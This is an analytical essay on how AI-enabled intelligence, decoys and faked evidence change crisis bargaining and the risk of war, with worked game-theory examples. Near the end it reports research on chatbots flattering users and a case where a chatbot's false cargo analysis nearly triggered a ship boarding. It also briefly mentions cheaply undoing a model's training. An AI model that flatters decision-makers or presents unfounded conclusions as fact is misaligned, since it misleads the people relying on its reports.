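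In the only stable outcome, both sides are unpredictable. B arms half the time and A makes the lower offer a quarter of the time, and neither can do better by changing its own odds. War happens when A makes the lower offer and B has armed, which is one time in eight. Neither side had private information at the start, but B created some by arming in a way that A could not predict or observe.

Governments can be unpredictable in this way without choosing at random, because secret budgets and hidden weapons programs have the same effect on a rival. Meirowitz and Sartori think their argument explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

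Even if states could count every weapon, some of this unpredictability would remain. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) describes rivals that can see each other's arsenals and repeatedly decide whether to add to them. Suppose one state has five units of arms and the other has four, and an attacker needs one and a half times as many as the defender to win. If the stronger state builds a sixth unit and the weaker state builds nothing, the stronger state can attack and win, so the weaker state has a reason to build a fifth. But if the stronger state expects this, a sixth unit would be a waste of money, and if the stronger state isn't going to build, the weaker state can save its money too.

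Both states again have to be unpredictable, and war follows if the stronger one builds arms and the weaker one does not. The risk is small when arms are cheap, because the weaker state almost always builds them. In this case, though, a satellite that photographed every weapon would warn the weaker state too late.

### What states show and what they hide

States do sometimes reveal military secrets on purpose. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study "clandestine capabilities", which depend on secrecy to work. Revealing such a capability, like revealing a secret battle plan, might win concessions, but the rival could then counter it. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it might be duplicated, and if the rival may not be able to counter it. Their main historical case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War.

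Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that Green and Long think earlier scholars paid too much attention to crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable. In a long peacetime competition, a state may gain more by impressing its rivals and allies than by keeping secrets. Holmes adds that a state can show what a weapon does without showing how it works. A weapon that stays completely secret may also perform poorly in battle, because its crews have never practiced with it in realistic conditions.

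Even the weapons that states display can mislead. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak observing that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas visibly on deck. American ships looked less impressive but carried better missiles inside their hulls. An AI system that judged navies by the weapons visible in photographs would wrongly rate the Soviet ships above the American ones.

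Green and Long's two conditions suggest that governments will keep many of their AI-related capabilities secret. A flaw in a rival's computer network is valuable only until the rival finds and fixes it, and there may not be another as good. A trick that fools a rival's image-recognition system may stop working after one round of retraining. As armed forces depend more on software, more of their strength will come from capabilities they are better off hiding.

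Software is also harder to observe than hardware. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. A photograph of a drone shows its size and shape, but not whether a recent software update made it much better at finding targets.

### Does AI favor the finder or the hider?

AI has made it easier to find things. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, says faster analysis has allowed some missions that would have been impossible a few years ago. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (August 2026) reports his example, the rescue in April of an American F-15 pilot shot down behind enemy lines. An intelligence official told the publication that operators now get a picture that draws on dozens or even thousands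 of data sources and updates every 15 minutes.

AI can also help an army to hide. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND assessment published by Burdette and colleagues in January 2026, treats hiding against finding as one of four contests that AI will affect. Burdette and colleagues recommend that the American military look for ways to use AI in support of "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience." (Mission command means senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them.) If the United States takes this advice, AI will make its forces harder for other countries to assess.

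RAND researchers call software that plans deception "fog of war machines," according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Such a system could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It could also let the enemy see some real forces if that would add to the confusion. AI could plan deceptions continuously, whereas past ones often depended on a few talented amateurs.

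More computing power may not be enough to find forces that a state is hiding. Combining reports from several sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method can solve every large case quickly. If three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the detections to one another. If decoys raise the number each sensor detects to 20, there are about 6 × 10³⁶.

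This limit is weaker than it sounds because it concerns the hardest cases. Most of those matches would put one vehicle in two distant places at once, so software can discard them immediately. The hider has to make wrong matches look plausible, which takes good decoys and some knowledge of the finder's sensors. A more basic limit, which RAND's researchers also mention, is that no AI can analyze information it doesn't have.

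Decoys can make an accurate detector less useful even when it mistakes few of them for real weapons. Suppose a country has 20 real air-defense batteries and 180 decoys, and a rival's AI labels 90 percent of each correctly. The AI will label 36 objects as real batteries, and half of those will be decoys. The rival could correct the total if it knew how many decoys there were and how often its AI made mistakes, but the country will try to conceal both.

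China's armed forces are already training to deceive and disrupt enemy AI, which they call "counter-AI warfare" (Singer and Graham, 2025, *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*). Troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. They also practice feeding false data to an opponent's systems and flooding its computers with noise. Chinese teams drill to notice when their own machines are wrong, which suggests that China expects its rivals to use similar tactics.

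Much of this evidence is about battles, where a decoy may have to work for only a few hours. Before a war, a government can watch a rival's base for years. Over that time, a real air-defense battery needs fuel, spare parts, trained crews and repairs, and AI is well suited to detecting batteries that never receive them. So AI may favor the hider in battle but the finder in peacetime, at least for large equipment. The finder's peacetime advantage is much smaller for software and plans, which leave fewer traces.

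### Plans chosen at random

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of a general who privately tosses coins to choose among several routes of attack. No AI could tell which route the general will choose, at least until the order goes out. Physics might in principle allow a machine to predict the tosses, but the machine would not have the information it needed.

Random choices limit prediction, but they do less to cause war than it might seem. Suppose an attack succeeds 70 percent of the time on an undefended route and 30 percent of the time on a defended one. If the attacker chooses between two routes at random, the defender will guess right half the time, and the attack will succeed half the time on average. Both sides can work out these odds in advance and agree on them, and therefore on a settlement, without knowing which route the attacker would take.

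B's unpredictable arming is more dangerous than the general's coin flip because, when the bargaining starts, B knows whether it has armed and A does not. The general can wait to flip the coin until the talks have failed, so neither side has an informational advantage during them.

Uncertainty about where an attack will come is very common. Lindsey cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, nearly three-quarters of which involved surprise about direction or location. The two sides can still agree on the odds if both know that several routes are possible. But if the attacker has something like the mobile harbors, which make an apparently hopeless route practical, the defender will misjudge the odds however well it understands randomness.

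### Faked evidence

AI can also produce convincing false recordings, images and documents. Bradley said at the August 2026 symposium that his staff had made fake AI content as a prank, and that outsiders probably couldn't have told it from the real thing. He warned that such tools are reducing leaders' confidence in digital information, which will make it harder for the United States to unite people against an attack or deter one. A military counterintelligence official told Defense One that "AI has made deception scalable" and that every source of information will become increasingly suspect.

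Bradley also expects AI agents to try to get into American intelligence databases and alter them. This could do more harm than a fake video on social media, because analysts are less likely to doubt an image from their own agency's archive.

Software that detects fakes may not be enough to prevent deception. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) argued that these detectors need genuine examples to compare with the fakes. An opponent can make such examples scarce by adding the telltale signs of a fake to its real communications. Analysts would then have reason to discard true messages, which can be as damaging as believing false ones.

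These warnings come from officials and analysts whose job is to watch for deception, and they don't measure how often it succeeds. Bargaining theory also implies that the damage should be limited, because rivals already discount claims that are easy to make, and a fake video is another such claim. Moving an aircraft carrier is still expensive, and several satellites can confirm the move. Fakes may do more harm to honest governments that want to prove something with recordings or documents. When American officials said in early February 2022 that Russia was planning to film a staged attack, they asked the public to trust secret intelligence. Even if a government in the same position today published an intercepted recording, Russia could say that AI had made it.

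### Small powers and great powers

The contest between finders and hiders may turn out differently for different pairs of states. A great power can afford satellites, spies and the best AI to watch its rivals, and decoys and secure networks to hide from them. A small power may be unable to do much of either. If so, AI will help the United States or China see smaller countries more clearly, but won't help them nearly as much to see each other. War caused by private information would then become less likely between a great power and a small one, but stay about as likely between great powers.

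This seems right about great powers, since RAND's advice to the American military and China's counter-AI training are both attempts to stay hard to read. It is less convincing about small powers, which often have the strongest reasons to hide because the threat to fight may be all they have to bargain with. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) analyzes a government dividing resources with groups that can challenge the division only by threatening violence. A government that wants to guarantee peace has to offer these groups enough to satisfy them even if they turn out to be strong, so they can get better terms by being hard to assess. Once the government prefers to run some risk of war, more uncertainty makes war more likely.

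Hiding can also be fairly cheap. A small country can dig tunnels, build decoys and use the same image generators as everyone else. Defense One gives the example of Ibrahim Traoré, the head of Burkina Faso's military government, who has used AI tools to influence people's views. A small country can also buy some of the tools used to find what others hide, as Iran reportedly did when it paid for control of a Chinese satellite.

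Better intelligence about a small power may not reveal its resolve. Trump had excellent intelligence on Iran but still misjudged how resolved it was. The small power also usually has a less clear view of its opponent. Iran could watch the American buildup, but it had no comparable view of what was happening in the White House.

### When bluffs fail more often

If AI exposes enough of a state's secrets, deception may no longer be worth the trouble, even if some stay hidden. In the example of B's hidden arming, an unarmed B does well only when A believes it is armed and offers 0.5. Suppose A's AI reveals the truth one time in four and nothing the rest of the time. Even if A offers 0.5 whenever it is unsure, an unarmed B now gets 0.5 three-quarters of the time and 0.3 the rest, for an average of 0.45, which is no better than it would do by arming.

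If the AI succeeds more than a quarter of the time, B will always arm, A will always offer 0.5, and there will be no war. So in this example, AI that usually fails can still remove the whole risk of war. If B used decoys to cut the AI's success rate to one in ten, the risk would be 7.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent without any AI.

The result depends on weapons being cheap. If arming cost B 0.15 instead of 0.05, B would be more tempted not to arm, and the AI would have to succeed more than three-quarters of the time to prevent war. Peace also involves more weapons here, because B always arms instead of arming only half the time.

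Detection can reduce arming in other cases. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarizes a model he developed with Alexandre Debs, in which a state considers a military investment that would quickly shift the balance of power. A rival that saw this coming would attack first. If the state is certain that the rival will detect the investment, it doesn't invest, and there is no war. But this holds only if the investment is perfectly transparent, and no AI could guarantee that for a secret weapons program.

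Catching bluffs could also make honest statements more valuable. Fearon notes that statements can be credible if rivals meet often enough in similar situations for a reputation to matter. If a government's claims about its forces repeatedly hold up when a rival's AI checks them, the rival may give its next claim some trust, though that trust will fade if the AI keeps catching the government bluffing.

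Bluffs about resolve are harder to catch in this way. When a government says it will fight over an island, a rival usually has to try to take the island to find out whether the government was bluffing.

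## Can better intelligence make war more likely?

In the example of hidden arming, AI that failed most of the time could still prevent war. But better intelligence doesn't always help. If it is imperfect, or if only one side has it, it may give a cautious government the confidence to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Some facts also give a government a reason to fight once it learns them.

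### Bolder demands

In the example of A's two demands, A makes the bold one only if it puts the chance that B is reluctant above 40 percent. If A starts at 30 percent, it makes the safe demand unless an AI system gives it reason to think B is reluctant. Suppose this system identifies either kind of B correctly only 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the system described earlier.

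In a hypothetical 100 such disputes, B is reluctant in 30, and the system correctly labels 21 of these "reluctant." B is resolute in the other 70, and the system wrongly labels 21 of these "reluctant." The "reluctant" label is therefore right half the time. Those odds are good enough to justify the bold demand, so A ends up in 21 wars that it would have avoided without the system.

If A had started at 50 percent, the same system would have cut the risk of war from 50 percent to 15 percent.

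| Accuracy of the system | Risk of war if A starts at 50% | A's average gain | Risk of war if A starts at 30% | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 62% | 19% | 0.005 | 27% | 0.003 |
| 70% | 15% | 0.025 | 21% | 0.021 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.075 | 7% | 0.067 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.100 | 0% | 0.090 |

For an A that starts at 30 percent, a system that is right less than about 61 percent of the time changes nothing, because even the label "reluctant" leaves A's estimate below 40 percent. Just above that level A begins to act on the label, although the system still makes many mistakes, and the risk jumps from zero to about 27 percent. Further improvements then make war less likely, but the risk returns to zero only when the system is perfect. (With more than two kinds of B, the jump would probably be more gradual.)

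A would still want the system. At 70 percent accuracy, A gains 0.3 in the 21 disputes where the bold demand works and loses 0.2 in the 21 where it leads to war, an average gain of 0.021 of the prize per dispute. B loses an average of 0.063, three times as much, and only the reluctant kind of B bears that loss. B would therefore be willing to pay A more than 0.021 not to use the system. But A could take the payment and use the system anyway, and B would have trouble finding out.

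The risk of war depends on which mistakes a system makes as well as how many, since only mistaking a resolute B for a reluctant one leads to war. Suppose a more cautious system misjudges only 5 percent of resolute Bs but recognizes only 40 percent of reluctant ones. It is right in about 79 percent of disputes, and the risk of war is 3.5 percent. A system with the same overall accuracy that is equally likely to misjudge either type would bring a risk of about 15 percent. But A gains more from the riskier system, 0.041 against 0.029, because it recognizes many more reluctant Bs.

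All this assumes that A knows how accurate its system is. If A believes the system is right 80 percent of the time but it is actually right 55 percent of the time, the risk of war rises from zero to 31.5 percent, and A loses on average.

Whether such systems would cause more wars than they prevented depends on how cautious governments already are. War is rare, which might mean that most governments make demands their rivals can accept. If so, many disputes resemble the one in which A starts at 30 percent. But many states are at peace because they have little to fight over, and a better estimate of resolve would make no difference to them.

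### Learning one's own strength

Governments are often unsure of their own strength, and AI could help them assess it. They already use secret exercises, weapons tests and proxy conflicts for this. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) gives the example of Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises, which were partly meant to help Russia judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. Before the 1991 and 2003 wars with Iraq, American administrations also privately tried to gauge how much war would hurt them politically at home.

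Gibilisco and colleagues model a dispute in which A offers B a share of a prize, and B accepts or fights. Neither side knows B's strength at first, but B can pay to learn it before the offer, and A can't see whether B has done so. In the model, the risk of war is highest when the cost of learning is moderate, even though B would learn more often at a lower cost.

Their formulas give the following results when B's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 35 to 65 percent and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

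| Cost to B of learning its strength | How often B learns | A's offer to B | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.0375 | Never | 0.40 | 0% |
| Just below 0.0375 | 86% | 0.40 | 43% |
| 0.025 | 93% | 0.43 | 38% |
| Below about 0.017 | Always | 0.45 | 33% |

If B hasn't investigated, it expects to win half the time, so war is worth 0.4 to it. If A is sure that B hasn't investigated, it offers 0.4 and keeps the rest. But this offer gives B the strongest reason to investigate, because when B is indifferent between accepting and fighting, almost any news about its strength would make one option better than the other. Half the time, B would discover that it could get more by fighting, by 0.075 on average, so the information is worth 0.0375 to it.

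Suppose state A makes an offer to state B, which can accept it or go to war. If B can learn its own strength at almost no cost, A assumes that B has done so and raises the offer to make war less likely. If learning has a moderate cost, B investigates only some of the time, and would not investigate at all if it expected a generous offer. A therefore offers less, and B is more likely to refuse if it discovers that it is strong.

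If AI made this kind of assessment steadily cheaper, the risk of war in the example would jump from zero to 43 percent and then fall to 33 percent. Some risk would remain because A still couldn't see what B had learned. The percentages depend heavily on the numbers chosen, but the same rise and partial fall occur whenever B's possible strengths vary enough and uncertainty is moderate compared with the costs of war.

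When uncertainty is greater, ignorance can cause war in another way. Suppose B's chance of winning could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. A's best offer to a B that knows its strength is now only 0.3, because a small increase would do little to prevent war. That B is weak enough to accept one time in three, but a B that hasn't investigated expects 0.4 from war and always refuses. If learning has a moderate cost, A sometimes makes the low offer to a B that hasn't investigated and so accidentally starts a war, which would have been less likely if B had learned its own strength.

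These results cover a narrow situation in which A makes a single final offer, only B can investigate, and B learns either everything or nothing. Gibilisco and colleagues note that B might do better by announcing that it had held exercises but keeping the results secret, and that leaks could also change the outcome. A real government could be badly wrong about its own forces even after careful study. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had broken into its computer systems.

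The model gives more reason for optimism about facts that both sides learn. When the uncertainty is entirely about who would win, greater uncertainty never makes war less likely and often makes it more likely. Greater uncertainty can make war less likely only when the uncertainty is large and at least partly about B's own costs of fighting, and learning has a moderate cost. Gibilisco and colleagues also cite Tchaouchev's 2025 study of the spread of cannons in the fifteenth century. Uncertainty about how well cannons worked led to more conflict at first, but conflict fell after battles had shown everyone what they could do. A secret AI assessment doesn't provide this kind of shared evidence, because only one side sees it.

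### Power, costs, demands and uncertainty

AI will affect other parts of the bargain at the same time as it improves intelligence. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, a paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, considers how military AI might change the power to win a war, its costs, what each side demands, and uncertainty about all of these. (Jon Lindsay is a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, not the Lindsey whose model of secret battle plans appeared earlier.)

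If AI makes a state stronger and everyone knows it, a rival should concede more, and the risk of war need not rise. But many military uses of AI depend on stealth and surprise, so a state may keep them secret. Suppose AI secretly raises A's chance of winning a war from 50 to 75 percent, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. A now wants at least 65 percent of the prize, but B still thinks it need give up no more than 60 percent. If both knew about the change, they could agree to give A anywhere between 65 and 85 percent.

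AI might also reduce the costs of war by replacing soldiers with machines. If it does so for both sides, the bargaining range shrinks. In the example of A's two demands, suppose automation cuts A's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.02. A failed gamble then hurts A less, so the bold demand is worth making whenever the chance that B is reluctant is above about 29 percent, instead of 40. If A initially puts that chance at 30 percent, it will now make the bold demand without any new intelligence, and war will follow 70 percent of the time.

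Using machines instead of soldiers also makes a government's resolve harder to judge. A government that sends soldiers shows that it is willing to lose them, but Lindsay writes that automated forces "literally have no skin in the game." An enemy can't tell whether a government uses machines because they work best or because it is afraid of casualties. The enemy may then attack civilians to find out how much harm the government will tolerate. Lindsay cites research on Pakistan suggesting that militants attacked civilians more after drone strikes. That fits the explanation, but the militants may have found civilians easier to reach than the people controlling the drones.

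AI can also give states more to fight over. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, so AI could make the island more important to the United States. The model measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, so doubling that value narrows the bargaining range as much as halving the cost.

Some of these effects work in the opposite direction. AI that destroys an enemy's forces more efficiently increases the enemy's losses from fighting, which widens the bargaining range. Lindsay also doubts that automated war will keep losses low, because in Ukraine both sides have used drones in a long war of attrition. The paper concludes that AI's overall effect is indeterminate, and it doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects. Still, it shows why forecasts of AI's effect on war must account for more than intelligence, since reducing the losses from fighting might cause more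 wars than better estimates of a rival's resolve prevent.

### Seeing a rival about to pull ahead

A perfect system would end the risk of war in the example of A's two demands, but when there is a commitment problem, a perfectly accurate forecast can lead a state to attack.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. War would cost each side 0.1, and the winner of a war this year would take both prizes. A has a 70 percent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it. If A expects the balance of power to stay the same, it prefers peace, because a share of 0.7 each year is worth 1.4.

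Now suppose A's intelligence service discovers that B will soon have AI that cuts A's chance of winning to 10 percent. Next year, B will give up no more than 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and A can't rely on a promise of better terms. Even if B hands over this year's entire prize, A will get only 1.2 in total, so it does better to attack now. Without the discovery, there would have been no war. Fearon pointed out that a declining state may fight because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

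In this situation, A may keep the peace because it is unsure whether the shift will happen. If A is due to receive 0.7 of the prize this year and either 0.7 or, after a shift, 0.2 next year, it prefers peace as long as it puts the chance of the shift below 20 percent. If a reliable report raises that estimate to 90 percent, A has a reason to attack, and even an offer of this year's entire prize would not stop it. But accurate intelligence can also remove a false fear, as the Corona photographs did when they showed that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles.

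Rendall and colleagues apply this concern to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly in an "intelligence explosion," in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They also give reasons to doubt that a state would do this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may fail, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

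Disbelief may not restrain leaders for long. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and clear evidence of very fast progress would make disbelief harder to sustain. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China will follow American AI development closely and that American companies and agencies probably can't keep its spies out. If so, China's fear of being overpowered will depend largely on whether the danger is real. But according to the same paper, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can be scaled up to superintelligence, so they could see all the data centers and still not expect a shift in power.

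A rival that sees the shift coming might try sabotage rather than war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which states respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, a threat meant to discourage such bids. That requires good intelligence, since a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. As in the model by Monteiro and Debs described earlier, near-certain detection could keep the peace, but a state that thinks it has a fair chance of escaping notice may go ahead, and its rival may discover the project halfway through.

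In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for preventive war over AI and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than one to prevent a rival from gaining one. So the greater danger may come when the leading country discovers that another is about to catch up.

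RAND later published a version called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, the report identifies four factors in the risk: the expected shift in power, how well an attack or other measure would prevent that shift, the losses from taking that action, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if these would come quickly and last. Clark sees a dilemma, because teaching leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. According to the report's abstract, reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could either increase the pressure to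 act early or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

The damage a war would do is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a visible shift in power would lead nuclear powers to fight. In the two-year example, if the damage to A were 0.6 instead of 0.1, fighting now would be worth only 0.8 to A. It would do better to accept 0.7 this year and 0.2 next year, even if it were certain of its decline. A would have less reason for restraint if it thought it could destroy B's nuclear forces first.

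Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak take a similar view of AI and war more generally in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). According to a summary by RAND, where they work, the six ways are new opportunities for aggression, preventive war, cheaper fighting, social upheaval, accidents, and bad advice from AI. They think none is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to control crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis procedures further limit the risk.

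That judgment is reasonable for major wars, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. Nuclear deterrence does little to protect a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. The list also doesn't clearly include the danger in the example of A's two demands, where the AI's advice is useful on average and A follows it sensibly. Human oversight might not prevent that war, because an official who checked the calculation would find that the bold demand was A's best choice.

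A country can make preventive attacks less tempting by making them harder. The RAND report suggests spreading AI development over several well-protected data centers with spare capacity, so that an attacker can't stop it by destroying a few sites. But a rival would then find it harder to tell how much computing power the country had, and might fear a bigger shift in the balance of power than the one actually coming.

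## Would rivals accept the same AI estimate?

Better intelligence can be dangerous when only one side has it, so giving both rivals the same estimate might seem safer. Suppose an AI model correctly estimates that states A and B each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and that each would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. Any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is then better for both than war.

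War may still follow if only A has this estimate. Suppose B puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent. B then wants at least 0.65, which would leave A with 0.35, less than the 0.4 A can expect from fighting. A could tell B the true figure, but B has little reason to believe it, since A would gain by understating B's chances whatever its model had found.

Two governments that have the same estimate and believe it can still go to war. Suppose B used to put its chance of winning at 25 percent, but has secretly obtained the same model as A. A doesn't know this and thinks B would still accept as little as 0.15, so it demands 0.85. B now expects 0.4 from fighting and refuses. If A had known what B had learned, it would have demanded 0.6, and B would have accepted. So the estimate prevents this kind of war only if both governments have it and believe it, and each knows that the other does.

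### Separate models and secret data

Governments feed their military AI information they would never show a rival. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American military software drew on vast amounts of data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources during the 2026 war with Iran. A rival can't rerun an estimate without the data behind it. If an American model gives the United States a 70 percent chance of winning and a Chinese model gives China 70 percent, each government can suppose that the other's model lacks relevant information, and both may be right about that.

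Governments also want control over the models. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with the AI company Anthropic and turned to OpenAI, a competitor, after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government that won't accept limits set by a company in its own country is unlikely to rely on a model that a rival helps to run. Two rivals might still buy similar commercial models. Microsoft was already offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for American top-secret networks in May 2024, Fortune reported. But outsiders can't tell what a model will conclude once it is reading secret files on a closed network.

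An estimate can also be worth more to a government when its rival doesn't have it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) describes a game in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets nothing; otherwise each gets 1/2. If an AI tells only one player where to look, that player's average rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but if it tells both, each averages 1/2 again. The players have no peaceful alternative, so the game resembles war more than the bargaining before it. Still, a government that thinks it may have to fight has a reason to keep its best estimates to itself.

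The main theorem in the same paper suggests that a shared model could also reveal too much. In nearly all two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's fairly easily. A war simulator used by both rivals, such as the one Kreps hopes for, would therefore be safer if it estimated only who would win, without showing how either side should fight.

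### Estimates that a rival can't check

A government that receives an estimate from a rival's model has to ask whether the model is good and whether the rival has tampered with it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, judged the language models of the time too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds into nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a more capable model doesn't prove that its owner is honest.

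Tampering is hard to rule out. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that before a state could trust limits on a rival's AI, it would have to verify that the systems it had seen behaved as the rival claimed and that there were no powerful systems it hadn't seen. Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can also cheaply undo some of its training. The same difficulties apply to estimates of who would win a war. One state could publish a model that gives each side a 50 percent chance of winning while planning its policy with another that puts its own chance at 70 percent.

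A model may also mislead its own government by producing the answers its leaders want. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Princeton research on a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with users. Talking to the chatbot had much the same effect on users as seeing only evidence for what they already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth." Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results.

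These studies were not about war planning, where a small push towards optimism could matter a lot. Suppose war would cost each side 10 percent of the value of what is in dispute, and each thinks it has a 55 percent chance of winning. Each would then accept a 45 percent share, which leaves room for a deal. If each consults a flattering model and raises its estimate to 65 percent, each wants at least 55 percent and no deal is possible. Each government would also have good reason to distrust the other's estimate, because officials may have chosen or adjusted the model to please their leader.

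A government could answer such doubts by showing its evidence, but it might lose the source by doing so. A photograph can reveal how sharp a satellite's images are, and a quoted conversation can reveal a tapped phone or a spy. The rival can then hide its missiles or change its codes, and the next estimate will be worse. Sharing only the conclusion protects the source but gives the rival little reason to believe the estimate.

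Businesses face a similar problem when they need to share secrets before making a deal. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that the parties can't credibly promise to use what they learn only for their mutual benefit. Companies can sign confidentiality agreements, although these require costly monitoring and lawsuits. Rival states have no court that could enforce such an agreement.

### The Chinese ship

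In spring 2026, an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyze the cargo list of a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting.

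The military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

The CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) credits officials with catching the error. They looked more closely at a special operations analyst's report just before the operation and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's retelling of CNN's story, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, credits the analyst instead, which is probably a misreading. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

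The incident shows that a chatbot's mistake can spread far once it looks like an ordinary intelligence report. Readers had no obvious sign that the central claim came from a chatbot. In his 2025 article, Shanahan had urged American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributed to assessments used in nuclear planning. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially in a crisis. A label on this report might have prompted officials to check it before the aircraft took off. But a single rule would be hard to apply across the government because different parts of it use different AI tools under different safety standards, according to officials who spoke to CNN.

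One error can't show how often such tools fail, since nobody outside the government knows how many similar reports were correct. It is also weak evidence about carefully tested systems. Developers could test a cargo-analysis system on thousands of past shipments whose contents are known, which would give users some idea of how often it might be wrong. They could also require the system to cite the record behind each claim.

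People can also blame AI too quickly. After the American missile strike on the school in Minab, many critics suspected an AI targeting error, but former military officials and others familiar with the bombing blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In the case of the ship, the chatbot made the error, but people chose to rely on it.

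*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction and deserved far more attention than it received. It did deserve more attention, but boarding one ship would have been several steps from nuclear war. China might have responded with a protest or by seizing an American vessel, and both governments would have had chances to stop escalating.

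China could probably have found out what was on board, but telling Washington might not have helped, because China would have denied carrying nuclear components whether or not the accusation was true. Letting Americans inspect the cargo would have been more convincing. The story also gives Beijing a reason to doubt future American accusations, including true ones that involve no AI.

### What an arbitrator can guarantee

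A neutral party could get around this distrust by making the estimate or proposing the settlement. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace between states with private information. They included direct talks, mediation and arbitration, however complex, as long as either state could reject a settlement and fight. They found that the answer depends on what kind of information is private.

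They could cover so many procedures at once because of the revelation principle. A neutral party could reproduce the results of any procedure by asking each state for its private information and then doing what the procedure would have done. If the states behave rationally in the original procedure, each will find it best to answer the neutral party honestly. So if no arrangement that makes honesty worthwhile can guarantee peace, no bargaining procedure can.

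Suppose first that both sides know who would probably win, but neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer. Fey and Ramsay's example is Britain's uncertainty about Hitler in the 1930s. An arbitrator can guarantee peace by offering each side a share equal to its chance of winning. If each side has a 50 percent chance, each gets half. Fighting would also give each side half on average, minus its losses, so both accept the offer no matter how much they are willing to suffer.

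Arbitration could be a good use for AI. The arbitrator needs only an estimate of strength that both sides accept, and doesn't need to know either side's resolve, which AI is bad at estimating.

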